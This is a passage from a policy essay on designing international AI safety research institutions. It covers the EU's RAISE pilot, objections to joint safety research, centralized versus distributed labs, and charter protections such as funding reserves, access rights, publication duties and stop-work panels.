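In November 2025 the Commission launched something much smaller, RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute and a "CERN for AI", meant to help researchers use AI to make discoveries faster. The pilot received €107 million, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, and the EU set aside another €600 million to give scientists time on planned AI supercomputers. Together the two sums are about 2 percent of what the Brussels think tank had asked for.

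The Commission argues that European scientists are adopting AI too slowly, which holds back their work. A virtual institute can use existing laboratories and budgets, and it can start without years of argument over where to build. Universitat de Lleida's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes plans to attract researchers from abroad and double the EU's yearly research spending on AI to over €3 billion. RAISE also has a part devoted to research on AI itself, which could include a safety program. But CORDIS's *Apply AI*, the call for proposals for that part, justifies it on the grounds of Europe's "technological sovereignty".

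Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They list six features that made CERN succeed, and RAISE lacks several of the most important. No treaty protects it, the Commission controls it, and it has no central site for talent and equipment. They also want each member country to send both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing council, as CERN's members do, so that neither group decides alone.

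The Centre for Future Generations criticized the Commission's plans on different grounds, arguing that adoption was slow because Europe has no trustworthy AI of its own. That criticism at least concerns the quality of the technology, while Hoos and Irgens mainly want Europe to stop being a "technological vassal" of American companies. None of the three sides is asking for a laboratory that does only safety research. If the Commission accepted its critics' demands, Europe would get a stronger institution with more money and a treaty, but that institution would probably compete with the companies it was supposed to make safer.

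RAISE has moved slowly despite being small. In August 2026 it was still a pilot and was recruiting its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

### Objections to joint safety research

Joint research could spread the knowledge it was supposed to contain. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised this risk and recommended limits on membership and strong information security. Hausenloy and colleagues gave the example of MAGIC's researchers finding a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model that is easier to understand. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore check all its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member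 countries.

However, outsiders can't correct results that are kept secret. Ho and colleagues hoped that internal review could give these results enough scrutiny. This review would work better if some reviewers came from outside the project and could publish their disagreements without revealing the method.

The same 2023 report on open-sourcing warned that companies might cut their own safety research if a public body did it for them. It suggested offering company researchers part-time or advisory posts in the joint project. These posts would keep them in contact with the project's staff, but they would still draw a salary from a developer and might hesitate to criticize it. Companies have good reasons to continue some safety work, since few customers will trust an AI agent that ignores instructions. Long-term research that helps no current product is most at risk. OpenAI ended its Superalignment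 team even though no international body existed to take over the work, so it is hard to say how much difference such a body would make.

Ho and colleagues also feared that a public project would pull experts away from the companies that build the models, and thought safety research might go better close to that work. Yoshua Bengio, one of their coauthors, now wants safety researchers to leave those companies. A new body could also attract people who would otherwise not work on safety, or keep them from moving abroad. Juijn and colleagues reported that only 71 percent of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe stay there to work. But European institutions have struggled to hire them. The EU's supercomputing body had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, and blamed a shortage of administrators and specialists. Britain's AISI recruited much faster, so public employers can compete if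 their governments let them bypass ordinary hiring rules.

The most difficult objection is that developers may refuse access because they fear that outsiders will copy a model or learn how they built it. Ho and colleagues answered that testers can often work through the same online connection as paying customers. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the model itself, but may be able to use an older one. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2023. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles in under five months, so a year-old model is a poor guide to the current danger. And in 2026 Anthropic released a new model without giving it even to the British institute.

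If companies refuse to give a safety body access to their frontier models, it has to study older models or build its own. A program that began by studying other developers' models could therefore take up capability development without any sponsor asking it to. A law requiring developers to give access would remove this reason for building frontier models.

Some advocates of an AI treaty think a research body is the wrong priority. In their view, the world mostly lacks the political will to enforce limits on AI, and a new laboratory would not stop anyone from exceeding them. They would rather have countries agree on red lines (things nobody may build or do) and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for such a body. This criticism is strongest against the European plans, which would add another competing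 developer.

This objection is weaker against research that makes inspection possible. Inspectors would need ways to tell what a data center is training without seeing a company's secrets, and these methods are immature. Negotiators on the nuclear test ban had the same difficulty until Project Vela showed them what distant instruments could detect. Hastings-Woodhouse would have her verification team study devices built into AI chips, and the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. Inspection research is probably the best subject for a first joint program, because companies have little commercial reason to do it themselves and governments can't rely on a treaty without it.

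### One large body or many groups

AISI's Alignment Project is a working alternative to a central laboratory. Its first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which could pay a few researchers for two or three years but would not cover training a large model. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about 21 percent of the total. That is close to Germany's share of CERN's budget, and small enough for the fund to survive if OpenAI withdrew.

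Central laboratories have the advantage when research needs a lot of compute in one place. In 2024 Europe's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most of them older models, according to Juijn and colleagues. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Dividing chips among universities lets many people run small experiments, but none of them can study a frontier model. A single site is also easier to guard, and a company is more likely to lend its best model to one well-protected laboratory than to 60 university departments.

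Having a variety of research approaches matters more when nobody knows which will work, as is still the case in much of AI safety. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that centralizing safety research could slow it down, and that several groups with different ideas would likely make faster progress. As a compromise, they proposed fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If one director chooses a poor direction, only that laboratory's time is wasted.

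Spreading research also protects it from capture, though in a limited way. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each organization has a 30 percent chance of being captured within ten years, and that these events are independent. For n organizations,

chance that all are captured = 0.3ⁿ

The chance that nobody independent remains to say that something has gone wrong is 30 percent with one large body and about 0.24 percent, or roughly 1 in 400, with five. Spreading the money does not save more of the research, because on average 30 percent of it is lost in both cases.

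The calculation fails if one event can capture all the groups at once. The 60 Alignment Project teams work in different places, but they all depend on one fund run by a British institute. A minister could affect all of them by closing that fund. Dividing one source of money among more groups does not protect against this, so the groups need several separate sources.

Forethought, a research nonprofit, examined the larger question of whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into one project. It found the effects on security and on the race with China uncertain. One project would give thieves fewer places to attack, but it might frighten rivals into trying harder to catch up or steal its work. Forethought leaned against a merger, mainly because it would give too much power to those who ran the project. Competing projects can expose one another's failures and give people alternatives.

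Sastry and colleagues saw stronger arguments on the other side. If every new frontier developer brings its own risk of accidents and theft, having fewer of them could be safer. An international project would also have a better claim than a private company to make decisions that affect everyone. But they too feared that an oppressive government might take control of it, and they found no widespread agreement on how to govern it.

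Both arguments are mostly about who controls very powerful AI, so they matter less for an organization that builds none. Someone who captured MAGIC would control the only advanced AI in the world, while the capture of the AI Safety Project would mean losing good research and a trusted voice. The case for centralization is therefore strongest for bodies that do the least capability development, and capture would do the most harm under the proposals that need the largest central laboratory.

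A mixed arrangement could keep most of the benefits of both centralized and distributed research. CERN runs the accelerators, while scientists from many universities design experiments and take the results back to their institutions. An AI version could put the secure computers and borrowed models in one place and let outside groups, paid by different funders, choose what to study. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed something similar, with sensitive work inside the central laboratory and the rest spread across partner institutions. Whoever allocated computer time would still have great influence and could quietly delay a critic's work for months.

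### Diplomacy in late 2026

None of the main current diplomatic efforts would create an international research laboratory. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Oversight suggests inspection or expert assessment more than research. A year is also very short for an agreement among rivals. ITER's members signed their agreement 21 years after the summit that proposed the project, and they had much less at stake.

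The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows what governments can agree on quickly. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These warnings would help safety researchers, who have few accidents to study. But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did two major developers, Google and Meta.

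Britain hopes to include more countries in Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. The G20 would have to agree to it. Both the United States and China are members, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text. Even if the compact only set standards, someone would still have to work out how to test whether they were met, and that could give several countries a reason to pay for joint research.

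A smaller group of countries could start sooner. Canada and Germany already fund LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, and Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project. These governments could fund shared research on verification without waiting for the United States or China, as CERN began with twelve European countries. They would have less influence over American developers, whose models they would need access to. The next chance for a large European commitment is the EU budget that begins in 2028, which CEPIS reports the Commission plans to use to expand RAISE.

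## Rules that could protect a safety mission

Governments write most of an organization's protections before it has done anything they object to. At that stage they share a purpose and give up little by promising independence. When circumstances change, each government is tempted to use the organization for its own ends. Political scientists have measured how well governments keep their written promises of independence despite this temptation.

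### What formal independence is worth

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, compared what the law promised 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries with how politicians treated them. The agencies covered fields such as energy, medicines and food safety. For formal independence, the researchers calculated new scores from data that the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi had already gathered on the agencies' legal rules, such as whether the head served a fixed term and who controlled the budget. For actual independence, they traced the careers of 321 chief executives and calculated two numbers for each agency:

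turnover = 1 / average years a chief executive stayed

vulnerability = share of changes of government that brought a new chief executive within six months

They combined these into one score, on the reasoning that an agency whose head changes with every government is probably not independent.

Formal independence helped, but only modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in formal protection raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale where the agencies ranged from roughly −2 to 1.9. The same increase in the strength of a country's rule of law had about twice the effect. Agencies were also more independent where more parties had to agree before a government could act. When Hanretty and Koop did not account for these differences between countries, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, which is practically zero.

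The measure has weaknesses. An obedient chief executive may also keep the job for years, although the researchers found little sign of this among those who had served longest. It covers only independence from politicians, so an agency could score well while doing whatever its industry wanted.

Rules and practice also differ in international organizations. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* covers 53 of them, including the World Bank and many United Nations agencies. He scored each one twice on the same six points, such as whether its staff draft the budget, whether its members vote by majority, and whether it has money from sources other than governments. He based the score for rules on founding documents, and the score for practice on financial accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, too weak in a sample of that size to rule out chance.

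Lall then compared both scores with performance ratings that five governments had published. Organizations with more autonomy in practice got clearly better ratings from four of the five. Autonomy on paper made no clear difference to any of the five governments' ratings. Good performance may earn an organization more autonomy, but Lall's tests suggest that this only partly explains the link.

Two food agencies in Rome illustrate the difference. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general proposes policies and members decide most questions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the policies, and members nearly always decide by consensus, which gives each member a veto. At the World Food Programme, the staff do write the plans. During the Cold War, they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal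 American opposition.

Lall thinks an organization keeps its autonomy when its work is too technical for delegates to second-guess and its outside partners have the resources and motive to defend it. AI safety research is certainly technical. Its outside defenders would have to come from universities, charities and other users of its findings, as happened when seismologists contradicted the Reagan administration about Soviet tests. A safety body's charter is still worth writing carefully, but it will work better if outsiders can see when someone breaks it.

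### A limited purpose and a separate home

Sponsors will probably ask a well-equipped safety body for work that is more useful to them than safety research. A treaty clause limiting the body to safety work gives its director grounds to refuse. CERN's ban on military work is the best-known precedent, but capability development is harder to recognize than military work because the same AI experiment can serve either safety or capability development.

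The clause would therefore have to define forbidden work by things an outsider can observe. It could bar the body from training a general-purpose model with more than, say, a tenth of the compute used for the largest model on sale. It could also bar the body from selling models and from giving any member or company early access to methods that make models more capable. A limit tied to the largest model would stay useful longer than a fixed number like the one proposed for MAGIC, which GPT-4 had already passed. Someone would still have to find out how much compute the largest model used, which developers often keep secret.

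The European Space Agency (ESA) has shown how such a clause can lose its force without being amended. Its convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", a phrase that also appears twice in the preamble (Parsonson, *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*). In June 2025 ESA's council cleared the way for a new optional program on resilience and security, which each member can choose whether to fund (ESA, 2025). In November, ministers gave the agency what ESA described as a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes". Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) reported that this was the first time ESA had funded an initiative to support its members' defense programs.

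The ministers' decision is easy to understand, because Europe had a war on its borders and satellite images that help an army can also help firefighters. But they made it through a resolution that read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". Members of an AI safety body could similarly decide that a stronger model is a safety tool because somebody needs it to defend against attacks. The treaty should name someone other than the members to interpret the clause.

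Founders can also keep the body out of any ministry that promotes AI, so that no official has to weigh a safety finding against an industrial plan. Congress did this for nuclear power when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. But separation has limits. In 2025, President Trump ordered even formally independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's goals. AEI, a Washington think tank, saw some merit in the order because these agencies had often done weak economic analysis. For an AI safety agency, however, such an order could bring back the conflict that separation was supposed to remove, even if the agency's statute didn't change. No single government could give such an order to a treaty body.

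### Money and computing power

A sponsor that sets the budget every year can punish an unwelcome finding within months. Multi-year commitments and a cap on the largest payer's share make this slower and less damaging. CERN resets its members' shares every three years. A member that owes more than about two years of contributions normally loses its vote. A member that wants to leave has to stay until the end of the year after it gives notice, so the others get at least a year's warning.

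However, nobody can force a government to pay. From 1980 onward, rich countries that disliked the FAO's direction reduced, delayed or withheld their contributions and sometimes threatened to leave. Lall attributes much of the FAO's financial trouble to these actions.

Frazier's study counts non-government funding as a protection against governments. In AI, the developers have the most such funding to give, but accepting it would make a research program dependent on them instead. Frazier warns that ties to industry can lead regulators and the public to doubt a researcher's findings. He also describes insurers as a better kind of private backer. In the United States, they developed the crash tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, because safer cars mean fewer claims. Companies that insure against AI accidents might have a similar interest in safety, although they would care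 most about the losses they cover and less about disasters too large to insure.

The body should also buy its compute instead of accepting it as a gift. A donation can determine which supplier the recipient uses, as Nvidia's pledge to British researchers and the model credits for the biosecurity laboratory show. Owning its chips would free the body from a donor's control but not from the manufacturer's, because a few companies make the best chips and the body will need new ones about every four years. Buying some every year would be safer than replacing them all at once. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that such chips are in short supply but that a computing center, unlike a particle accelerator, can grow in stages.

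To compare the two kinds of dependence, suppose a body has resources worth 500 million a year and a cash reserve of 250 million. In one version, governments fund the whole budget in cash, and the largest contributor pays 25 percent. In the other, two donors supply 40 percent of the budget (200 million) as compute, in equal shares.

| | The largest member leaves | One compute donor withdraws |
|---|---|---|
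| Yearly loss | 125 million | 100 million |
| How long the reserve lasts | 2 years | 2.5 years, at the donor's own prices |
| What the body must find | Cash from other members | Chips or computer time |

The donor's withdrawal is the smaller loss but could do more harm. The donor set the value of its gift, and the market price may be higher. If replacement compute cost 50 percent more than the donor's figure, the reserve would last 20 months instead of 30. If chips were scarce and took 18 months to arrive, the body would lack half of its donated compute for that time, however much cash it held.

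The departing member would also have to give notice. Under a rule like CERN's, the notice period and the reserve together would give the body three to four years to find new money or shrink in an orderly way. A donor, by contrast, can stop giving at once unless a contract prevents it. The founders would need to pay for the reserve at the start, because building it by saving 5 percent of the budget each year would take ten years.

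### Access and publication

Developers can currently refuse to let a safety body test a model, as Anthropic did with the British institute, but a legal right of access would end that. Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without binding rules, and notes that aerospace companies already have to share information to meet safety requirements. American law also requires the Energy Department to let a small independent agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, into its nuclear weapons plants.

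An access law could fail if it is vague. A company could comply by offering researchers the same online access its customers have, or by handing over a model the day before release. The law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, set a minimum testing period, say when researchers may examine a model's inner workings, and name someone to settle disputes quickly.

An international body has the further problem that a treaty binds governments, each of which must then pass its own law. If the United States stayed out, the members could still make testing a condition of selling AI in their countries. That would cover American companies' products but not their unreleased models.

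A duty to publish makes it harder to suppress findings that embarrass a sponsor or a developer. The body would release every result within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a review panel found that specific details would help someone cause serious harm. The panel would have to announce that it had withheld something, give a general reason and review the decision later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes an American precedent. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the report within 60 days, apart from material that could threaten national security.

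A sponsor could defeat such a rule by defining "hazard" so broadly that it covered reports in general, as the halt at the American AI center did. Neither the developer nor officials who would be embarrassed by a result should sit on the review panel. A researcher who disagrees with the panel should be free to say so publicly without revealing the details.

### Directors and staff

Politicians seldom need to fire an agency's head. In most of the political replacements that Hanretty and Koop describe, the government waited for the term to end and chose someone else. For example, after Labour came to power in Britain in 1997, it did not reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers thought he was not up to the job, and others thought he had refused to open inquiries that ministers wanted for political reasons. A director hoping for a second term has a reason to avoid such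 conflict with ministers. A single long, nonrenewable term, perhaps seven years, would remove that reason.

Who chooses the director may matter less than founders expect, though they tend to argue about it. In *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, Hanretty and Koop (2011) analyzed the statutes of 175 agencies around the world. They explain in a later paper that a fixed term and a ban on holding other public offices fit with the other signs of formal independence, but the method of appointment did not.

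Even with a fixed term, a government may dismiss the director, as President Trump did with a nuclear regulator in 2025, or leave the post empty. Even CERN's convention lets the council postpone an appointment and give a temporary replacement whatever powers it chooses. The charter could make a vacancy less attractive by keeping the old director in office until the new one arrives.

The body could also limit its staff's ties to AI companies, because a researcher who hopes to join a developer soon may judge its models leniently. It could forbid staff to own shares in developers, keep new recruits from working on their former employer's models, and require departing staff to wait a year, with pay, before taking a company job. These rules would discourage some good applicants.

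A small staff that stays for a long time can make up for some of that. Frazier reports that fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the highway institute's tests of new cars, and that on average they have worked there for decades. They could build up experience because cars change slowly. An AI researcher who spent decades away from the companies would find it much harder to keep up.

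### Reviews and the power to stop work

Safety research can speed up capability even when everyone follows the charter. Each large project should therefore have a review of its likely effect before it starts, as some virus experiments do in the United States, and another review after it ends. The reviewers would estimate how many months sooner adequate safety and dangerous capability would each arrive because of the project.

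Such estimates will often be guesses, and a team that wants approval will guess in its own favor. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AGI project draws on a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned against confusing the measurement of a risk with the decision to accept it. The council did not want the two jobs in separate offices, because the staff might stop talking to each other, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify a separate team.

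The later review is probably more useful, because by then the reviewers can see whether developers adopted the method and what they used it for. They can't undo the project, but they can compare the result with the forecast and learn whose forecasts to trust. To limit paperwork, the body could exempt small projects that use little compute.

Some projects will look too dangerous to continue, and a director with a deadline may not want to stop them. An outside panel with the power to stop work counters that pressure. The nuclear weapons board has a right of entry but can only advise. The Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. France's nuclear regulator, by contrast, had the power to stop assembly of ITER and did so for a time.

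Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board vote at several checkpoints, such as before training a large model and before giving it access to new systems. The technical team would have to show that going ahead is safe, and the board could approve only by a supermajority. She would also let any technical worker halt a training run, though longer halts would need more senior approval. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power with a cord that stops the production line.

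A panel can block projects more easily if they need its approval than if it must vote to stop them. If four of its five members must approve a project, any two can block it, whereas a majority vote to stop it takes three. The difference is larger when seats are empty. With only two members in office, no project can get four approvals, so every project is blocked. If the panel instead needs a majority of its five seats to object, two members can't block any. Requiring approval gives governments a reason to fill the seats, but it also gives them a stronger reason to abolish the panel if it becomes a nuisance.

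A government can also appoint its allies to the panel. American law reduces this risk for the nuclear weapons board by requiring members to have expertise in nuclear safety and allowing no more than three of the five to be from one party. An expertise requirement is harder to write for AI because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on its largest risks.

The panel also needs to hear from staff. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

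The last protection is a date, perhaps ten years after the founding, when the body must justify itself or close. Nobody in the Manhattan Project had a duty to ask whether it should continue after Germany's defeat. Many American states have passed "sunset" laws that close agencies unless legislators renew them, which they usually do. But each renewal gives sponsors a chance to demand something in return. A safety body seeking renewal might also turn to popular applications of AI because prevented disasters are hard to show. The choice of reviewers matters too. In the genome project, officials whom the ethics advisers had criticized picked the committee that judged the advisers. People with no role in funding or running the body should do the review and publish it before the members vote.

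### Where the rules conflict

A right of access conflicts with a duty to publish, because the more a body learns about unreleased models, the more commercial secrets and dangerous details it holds. Chatham House reports a worry among researchers that some tests would require copying a company's model, which could help it spread before anyone has tested it properly. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look to the highest-security biological laboratories for guidance on running a shared AI laboratory. Scientists in those laboratories keep the pathogen inside and still publish much of what they learn about it. An AI body could likewise keep the models and the riskiest methods inside while publishing its conclusions. When a conclusion is itself dangerous, such as a finding that a certain kind of model can now design a pathogen, the review panel has to decide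 whether to publish it.

A safety program that keeps its distance from AI companies will find it harder to maintain its expertise. Chatham House sees a risk that large technology firms would capture a CERN for AI, but also that its researchers would miss what is happening if they worked far from those firms. The program could send staff to work inside a developer for six months at a time, while paying their salaries itself and having them report to it. It could also apply the strictest employment rules only to directors and to people who judge particular models. It is reasonable to make a director wait a year before joining a company, but a young researcher who had to wait that long could miss several generations of models.

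A strict charter is hard to keep current when the technology changes every few months. In December 1967, CERN's council recommended changes to the organization's convention so that it could run a second laboratory. The changes took effect in January 1971, after every member had accepted them. If an AI body needed three years to update its definition of forbidden work, it would be enforcing an outdated definition for most of that time.

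CERN's documents suggest a solution. Every member must consent to a change in the convention, but two thirds of the members can amend the financial rules attached to it, provided the change does not conflict with the convention. An AI treaty could similarly put its purpose in the main text and its technical limits in an annex that is easier to amend. To stop members from weakening the purpose through the annex, the outside panel would have to approve any looser limit, but members could tighten limits without its approval.

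### When members want a model of their own

Suppose the body has a charter like CERN's with these protections added. After five years, a rival country's AI pulls ahead, and several ministers ask the body to build a competitive model for their countries' companies and government departments. They could try to get it in several ways.

| What the ministers try | What blocks it | Who could override the block |
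|---|---|---|
| Tell the director to build it | Staff may not take instructions from governments | Two thirds of the members, by replacing the director |
| Add it to the body's program | The ban on capability work | All the members together, by amending the treaty |
| Call it a safety tool | The panel's power to interpret the ban | All the members together, by taking that power away |
| Pay for it as an optional extra | A ban that covers every program, whoever pays | All the members together, by amending the treaty |
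| Leave and build it at home | Nothing | No override needed |

Replacing the director would not be enough, because the successor would face the same ban and the panel could still stop the training. The ministers' best chance of getting the model trained would be to call it a safety tool. Under CERN's actual convention, member states that disagree about its meaning can go to the International Court of Justice if the council fails to settle the matter. Only member states can do this, so a small country would have to sue its allies, and if no country objected, the staff could not bring the case. Giving the panel the final say on what the ban covers would force the ministers to ask for an open change to the treaty, which one unwilling member could refuse.

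Optional programs could be an easily overlooked way around the ban. Both ESA and CERN let members join some programs and skip others, which keeps large projects affordable. This also weakens opposition, since a country that dislikes a program can stay out and pay nothing. A safety body's charter could allow optional programs but apply the ban to all of them.

No rule could stop the members from abandoning the safety mission if they all agreed to. They could rewrite the treaty, or close the body and open a new one at the same site. The treaty also could not stop the country hosting the computers from seizing them, although that would openly break its promise to the other members.

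Ministers who could not get a unanimous vote could withdraw their countries instead. If one country paying 25 percent of the budget left to build its own model, the reserve would cover its share for two years, so the remaining members would not have to give in to keep it. If three countries that together pay 60 percent all left, the body would lose 300 million a year, and the reserve would last ten months.
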